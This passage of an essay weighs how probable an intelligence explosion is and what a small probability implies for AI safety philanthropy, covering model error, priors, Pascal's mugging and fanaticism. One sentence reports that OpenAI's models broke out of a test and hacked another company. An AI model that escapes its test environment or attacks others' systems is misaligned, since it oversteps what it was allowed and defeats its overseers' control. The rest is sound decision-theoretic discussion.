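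Four steps are few enough to keep the error from the multiple-stage fallacy small, provided we estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. If someone split the third step into ten conditions and gave each 80%, they would get 11% for that step, and we should check whether they had considered how meeting one condition would affect the probability of the next.

### What if the argument itself is wrong?

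Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss a different source of error in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety analysis concludes that an accident has a chance of one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the accident if the analysis is correct. The analysts may have used a false theory, a poor model or a bad calculation, and the chance of such a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion. If *X* is the event and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

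P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

We can apply this to the four-step calculation. Chalmers's way of dividing up the problem might be misleading, perhaps because "intelligence" isn't a single quantity that can rise step by step. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the division is misleading, and that in that case we would put the probability of an explosion at 10%.

| Result of the argument | Result after allowing for error |
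| --- | --- |
| 35% | 30% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 1.5% | 3.2% |
| one in a million | 2% |

Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning hardly changes the middle figure, but it makes the very small ones unjustifiable. Even after careful reasoning, someone would have to be almost certain they had made no mistake to justify a probability of one in a million, and nobody is that certain about AI decades from now.

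The result depends heavily on the fallback figure, which we can't derive from the argument we have just assumed to be wrong. For some claims the fallback should be tiny. If we found a mistake in one proof that perpetual motion is impossible, we would still be almost sure that it was impossible. People who find an intelligence explosion similarly far-fetched will choose a very low fallback, and their overall estimates will stay low. A fallback of 10% seems reasonable to me only because informed people disagree widely and few of them can rule the event out.

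The AI Futures Project provides an example of model error. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Suppose you had been 80% confident in that model, and thought there was a 30% chance of such a speedup if the model was wrong. Once you accept that the speedup has happened, your confidence in the model should fall to about 35%.

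Lifland and colleagues agree that the model went wrong and discuss possible reasons. But they made one of their new forecasts with the same model, by discarding all the simulated histories that disagreed with METR's estimate. The remaining histories give a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a legitimate way to update a model we trust, but if the evidence suggests that the model itself is wrong, the few histories that happened to fit are a weak basis for a new date. The disagreement could also come from an error in METR's estimate rather than in the model.

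### Do extraordinary growth claims start with a low probability?

Thorstad would object to starting with a value like 0.3 for AI++. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability (the probability a claim deserves before we consider the specific evidence for it), require extraordinary evidence. He counts an intelligence explosion among them because very few quantities grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He concludes that we should give it low credence until its proponents offer many excellent reasons to believe it, and that showing it is possible is not enough.

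Suppose his prior for the third step is 1%, a figure he doesn't give. The evidence is mainly estimates of *r* near the threshold and signs that AI is speeding up research. We would probably see both even if progress were going to stop at AI+, so they might be only two or three times as likely if AI++ is coming. Evidence this weak would raise the 1% to between 2% and 3%, and the total probability of an explosion to between 1% and 1.5%, so the answer depends mostly on the prior.

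The prior depends on how we describe the hypothesis. If the claim is that intelligence will grow hyperbolically through several orders of magnitude, the natural comparison is with quantities like world population, and the prior is low. If it is that machines will far surpass a natural ability once engineers can reproduce it, we might compare it with flight or arithmetic, where machines far outperform birds and people, which suggests a high prior. Denying an explosion can also sound extraordinary, because it implies that millions of researchers, each better than the best human, could work for decades without building anything much more intelligent than themselves.

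None of these descriptions is neutral, because each makes a different set of past cases seem relevant. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same problem when they disagreed about whether past growth rates could predict the effects of AI. But some of the claims imply others, which limits the priors we can choose. If hyperbolic growth continues to AI++, then AI++ will arrive, but it could also arrive through slower growth. Hyperbolic growth to AI++ therefore can't be more probable than the arrival of AI++.

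Thorstad's low prior is appropriate for hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't automatically apply to the much slower growth that Chalmers's version needs. Transistor counts have grown at that slower rate for decades, though Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has shown that intelligence behaves the same way.

He also risks counting some evidence twice. If we give the claim a low prior because rapid growth usually slows, we can't lower its probability again by citing population growth and Moore's law as examples of growth that slowed. Diminishing returns in AI research are separate evidence, and the estimates of *r* already include them.

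For Chalmers's version, a sceptic could more reasonably give the third step a starting probability of about 10%. Evidence that is two or three times as probable if AI++ is coming than if it isn't would raise this to between 18% and 25%, and the total to between 9% and 13%. To keep the total below 1%, the sceptic's final probability for the third step would have to be less than 2%. Neither the history of growth nor the measurements of AI research can support that much confidence that the step fails.

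## How much should a small probability of an explosion count?

An intelligence explosion could matter a great deal to our decisions even if it will probably never happen. In 2010, Chalmers listed some possible consequences, including a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and the end of the human race. He concluded that even a small chance of an explosion gives us reason to think about how to influence the outcome. In 2012, he wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now.

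Chalmers was replying to two critics who thought other topics deserved more attention. McDermott named environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If a hundred people think about the singularity, thousands can still think about the internet and millions about the environment.

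This is hard to dispute as a claim about attention, since a hundred people are about one in 80 million of the world's population. It is less helpful for decisions about money, because a donor who gives £1,000 to one cause can't give the same £1,000 to another. It also doesn't help us decide whether to add more people after the first hundred.

### The difference an action makes

The standard way to compare uncertain benefits is by their *expected value*. To calculate it, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For example, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5.

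Suppose there is a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion and, if one happens, a 10% chance that it kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 8 million expected deaths. This figure measures the danger, but it doesn't tell us how much to spend on it. If nothing we do can change the risk, we should spend nothing. For a decision, we need to know how much difference the action would make. If some research would remove a thousandth of the risk, it lowers the probability of extinction by

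0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, and saves 8,000 expected lives. If the probability of an explosion is only 1 in 10 billion, the same research saves 0.00008 expected lives.

GiveWell (2010), which recommends charities to donors, made the same distinction in a blog post about the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky founded. GiveWell said that AI brings enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but concluded that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

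Whether 8,000 expected lives is a lot depends on what it costs to save them and what else the money could do. Suppose a hundred researchers cost £10 million a year. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson imagines a donor who could very probably save a life by giving £1,500 for mosquito nets. At that price, £10 million would save about 6,700 lives. The table shows how much of the risk the researchers would have to remove in a year to save as many expected lives as the nets.

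| Probability of an explosion | Expected lives saved by removing a thousandth of the risk | Share of the risk they must remove to match the nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 120,000 | 1 part in 18,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1 part in 12 |
| 1 in a million | 0.8 | more than all of it |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00008 | more than all of it |

If the chance is 1%, a year's work by a hundred people does slightly better than the nets if it removes a thousandth of the risk. But if the same result takes twenty years, the nets are about seventeen times better. A 1% chance therefore makes the research worth considering, but doesn't establish that it is better than the nets. If the chance is below about 1 in 120,000, the nets do better even if the researchers eliminate the risk.

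These calculations count only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If people settled a hundred planets, and each planet supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, with everyone living for a century, a quintillion (10¹⁸) people would live in total. Counting them raises the figure in the bottom row from 0.00008 to 10,000 expected lives, so the research saves more expected lives than the nets even though an explosion almost certainly won't happen. Many people find this reasoning suspicious, and a thought experiment about a mugger helps explain why.

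### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Hájek and Jackson examine how this wager fares under different assumptions about value and probability, including finite rewards and extremely low probabilities. Yudkowsky described a finite version in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people.

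The number in the threat is 3↑↑↑↑3. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, which is still tiny compared with 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky was worried about AI systems that assign probabilities by a formal rule, under which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. If describing a bigger threat takes ten more bits of program, the rule divides its probability by about a thousand. But adding one arrow takes very little extra program and multiplies the number of victims by far more than the rule reduces the probability, so a system that maximised expected value by this rule would pay. Yudkowsky was sure that paying was wrong, but wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

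*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger gets him to admit that there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mugger is honest, and offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. He can reject every such offer if the probability he assigns to being paid falls faster than the promised sum rises.

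The mugger answers by claiming magic powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Because the reward is finite, he can't object that infinite values lead to paradoxes.

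### Is concern about AI a case of mugging?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He wrote that supporters often told him the institute's goal was so important that funding it would be a good investment even if the probability of success were tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met had made this argument, and that for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with them. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, the journalist Dylan Matthews heard the same argument at a conference and made the same objection.

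Karnofsky had explained in 2011 why he rejects such arguments. We have a rough idea of how much good actions usually do, so when someone makes an uncertain estimate that an action will do vastly more, we should move that estimate towards the usual figure. Assume that benefits follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, and that the estimate *e* has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *u*. The adjusted estimate is then

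*e* × *s*² / (*s*² + *u*²).

If *s* is 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, bigger promises count for less, so we don't pay the mugger.

The adjustment goes in the right direction, but the formula makes it too large. On a normal distribution, a benefit 1,000 times larger than usual is practically impossible, yet eradicating smallpox did far more good than a typical project. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, and considers how far that would help him plan for future muggings.

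Yudkowsky replies that his argument doesn't use tiny probabilities. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he complained that people hear about a huge payoff and dismiss the gamble as another Pascal's wager, even though a large payoff doesn't make the probability small. He also thinks that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities, because if any probability is enough, no evidence about the probability can change the conclusion. Karnofsky acknowledged that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the institute also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities.

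Karnofsky seems right that many supporters used a bad argument, and Yudkowsky seems right that his own case was different. To show that Yudkowsky's case fails, a critic has to argue that the probability is tiny or that the institute's work wouldn't lower the risk, and pointing to the size of the stakes doesn't establish either claim.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, raises a related worry about movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes. At odds of 1 in 1,000, someone who doesn't mind risk should spend up to nearly $1 million worth of effort on a chance of winning $1 billion. Szabo thinks the trouble with such reasoning is general uncertainty. If we can't tell odds of 1 in 1,000 from odds of 1 in a million, we can't tell whether to spend $1 million or $1,000. The same problem arises with larger probabilities. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of an explosion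 was 1%, estimates of how much a research programme would reduce the risk from AI could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Three ways to treat tiny probabilities

Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny enough probability of a large enough value can outweigh any modest good that is certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that rejecting this view is harder than it sounds, because doing so also has implausible consequences. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That seems a good trade. He then keeps offering to multiply the years by ten in exchange for another 0.1% cut in the probability. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

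Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must accept one of three uncomfortable conclusions:

- It can be *reckless* and approve of the final ticket, giving up a certain year for almost certain death.
- It can be *timid* and turn down one of the trades, however many extra years it offers, to avoid a slight reduction in the probability.
- It can deny *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each trade is then an improvement, but the last ticket is still worse than the first.

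Someone who takes the third way could accept every trade, then pay to get the original ticket back, and be ready to start again.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends fanaticism mainly because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to cap how much value can count, so that no promise is large enough to tempt Pascal. But each extra happy life then counts for less as the total approaches the cap, so whether we should take a risk today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, although nothing we do can affect them. Wilkinson's view avoids this problem, but it means Pascal should hand over his wallet if his probabilities are as he says.

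Bradley Monton (2019) proposes ignoring probabilities below a threshold, which he sets for himself at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. With that threshold, Pascal keeps his wallet, since he gave the mugger only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance. The threshold works less well against the devil, because someone who maximises expected value above it will accept about 35,000 of the trades before refusing, and will almost certainly die that night. A threshold of 1 in 10,000, which the naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century, stops the trading after about 9,200 offers, but the ticket is already almost worthless by then.

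A threshold also makes the answer depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In a lottery with 10 quadrillion tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below Monton's threshold, but we can't ignore the possibility that some ticket wins. A threshold can also stop a group from preventing a disaster. If ten million people could each remove a 1 in 10 million chance of the disaster, together they could prevent it for certain, but none of them will act if they each ignore chances below 1 in a million.

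None of these positions is comfortable, and philosophers have not agreed on which to accept. Fortunately, most decisions don't require us to choose.

### Where the dispute begins

A 1% chance is far too large for any of this to apply. Even Buffon's threshold, which is higher than Monton's, is a hundred times lower than 1%. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 1%, and aircraft engineers aim to keep failures that would destroy an airliner below about one per billion hours of flight.

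Disagreement about tiny probabilities starts to matter at around 1 in a billion, and only when the stakes are enormous. There is no sharp boundary. When we counted only people alive today, mosquito nets beat AI research at a probability of 1 in a million without any special rule for small probabilities. The disagreement affected the result only when we combined a probability of 1 in 10 billion with a quintillion future lives.

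But the chance that a particular action makes the difference can be much smaller than the chance of an explosion. In the example with a 1% chance of an explosion, £10 million of research lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. A donor who gives £1,500 pays for about a 6,700th of that research, so their gift lowers the probability by roughly 1.5 in 10 billion. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold would ignore both the gift's effect and the whole research programme's.

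The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an American voter had an average chance of about 1 in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Few people call voting a case of Pascal's mugging, because voters decide the result together. The donor's chance is about a hundred times smaller, but the comparison still holds if many donors together pay for something that works. Applying the threshold to each contribution separately would fail in the same way as it does with the ten million people.

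*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a harder case. A mugger asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint of beer. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it, rather than on a claim to magic powers. Since so many lives are at stake, even that chance seems to justify buying the pint.

The tiny chances that buying the pint makes the future better or worse may not cancel exactly, even if they seem about equal, and any small difference would matter when multiplied by quadrillions of lives. A donor to AI research can give a better reason for expecting a benefit, such as evidence that the research finds dangerous behaviour before companies release a model. Without such a reason, the donor is in much the same position as Pascal's descendant.

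### Does early work help?

Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute had no good reason of this kind. It was working on "Friendliness theory", its name for trying to work out how to give a superintelligent machine goals that would be good for people. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Some of the work reminded him of an attempt to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

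Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. He called such systems tools, in contrast to agents, which act for themselves. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The institute's concern with agents was therefore more relevant than Karnofsky expected. His doubts about its theory have held up better than his prediction about tools, because today's developers train models on text and feedback instead of writing down a formal goal for them to maximise.

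Thorstad generalises the worry. Safety methods for the rule-based AI of earlier decades might be largely useless for today's neural networks, and methods for today's systems might be just as useless for whatever replaces them. If powerful AI is far off, he suggests, it might be better to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more, have more money and, with luck, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

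The case for waiting depends on when the explosion might happen as well as how likely it is. Suppose the 1% chance is spread evenly over a century. If we wait ten years, we do nothing about the tenth of the risk that falls in that decade, but we can still reduce the rest. Waiting is better if it makes the work more than about 11% more effective, which seems quite possible. But if nearly all of the 1% falls in the next ten years, work done after that can reduce almost none of the risk. Thorstad's suggestion was more persuasive when human-level AI seemed a century away than it is now, when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

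Chalmers accepted that thinking about the singularity might not significantly improve the outcome, but he pointed out that we can't make a reasoned judgement about that without first doing a good deal of thinking. This is a good argument for paying a small group to investigate. It weakens as the group grows, because at some point we should expect results, and a lack of them would be evidence against paying for more research.

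### Could it do harm?

The calculation so far assumes that the research lowers the risk or at worst does nothing. Karnofsky thought that the Singularity Institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would make extinction more likely. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent agent, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the institute's argument that the agent was safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because nobody would have been able to test the theory first.

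If the research that might remove a thousandth of the risk could instead add a thousandth, its value depends on how likely each outcome is. With a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600. At 50% each it is zero, and with a 40% chance of helping and a 60% chance of doing harm, there is an expected loss of 1,600 lives. Raising the stakes doesn't help someone who can't tell which of these estimates is closest to the truth, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

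Knowing that the stakes are enormous isn't enough to decide whether an explosion should come sooner or later, and this has already been a practical problem. Thorstad notes that Yudkowsky originally founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, because he thought it would solve many of the world's worst problems. In 2001, Yudkowsky described reaching it as fast as possible as the "Interim Meaning of Life". A donor who looked only at the stakes could have paid the institute to speed up AI in 2001, then paid it to guard against AI's dangers ten years later.

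Even donors who want to reduce the risk don't have to give to whoever is already working on it. Karnofsky considered threats to human survival a promising area for philanthropy, but suggested that donors who cared about them could put money in a fund for future grants until they found a better organisation. He thought that being the only group working on a problem wasn't enough to deserve support.

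In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about the potential risks of advanced AI, but he still referred readers to his 2012 reasons for rejecting the argument from tiny probabilities. He apparently came to take the risk more seriously without accepting that argument.

### What doubts about an explosion mean for philanthropy

Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis significantly affected philanthropy through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The hypothesis helped shift giving from causes such as global health to *longtermist* ones, which aim to improve the distant future. Harris notes in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, that longtermists' central example of what to fund includes reducing the risk from AI. If an explosion is improbable, that example becomes less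 convincing, at least to donors who are concerned about AI because of the explosion argument.

How much a donor should change depends on how far the probability falls. With the earlier figures, cutting the chance of an explosion from 15% to 3% reduces the benefit of removing a thousandth of the risk from 120,000 expected lives to 24,000. That is still more than three times as many as the same £10 million would save if spent on nets, so a donor who accepted the other figures would have no reason to switch to nets. But if the research removed only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, it would save 1,200 expected lives even at a 15% chance of an explosion, which is fewer than the nets would save. Thorstad's arguments about growth concern the chance of an explosion. The share of the risk that research can remove is more uncertain and affects the result just as much.

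AI could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad approves of attempts to argue this separately, but he thinks people who do so have more to prove, partly because slower progress makes it harder to argue that one system will take control. Weaker systems might cause financial disasters or misfire weapons, but that falls far short of destroying humanity. He adds that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do that. These are good reasons to demand more detailed arguments, but even donors who expect no explosion have a risk to estimate.

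Doubts about an explosion also affect decisions about its possible benefits. Some people pay companies to preserve their brains in the hope that future technology will let them live on in digital form. Thorstad points out that the longer this technology takes to arrive, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company to go out of business. He also discusses windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share any profits above a very high level. If an explosion is coming, he thinks such agreements are among the most important policies we could adopt today, because a few companies might soon control most of the world's economy. If AI develops more slowly, they are less urgent but still worth having. They would also cost very little if the explosion never came, because companies pay only if their profits exceed that level.
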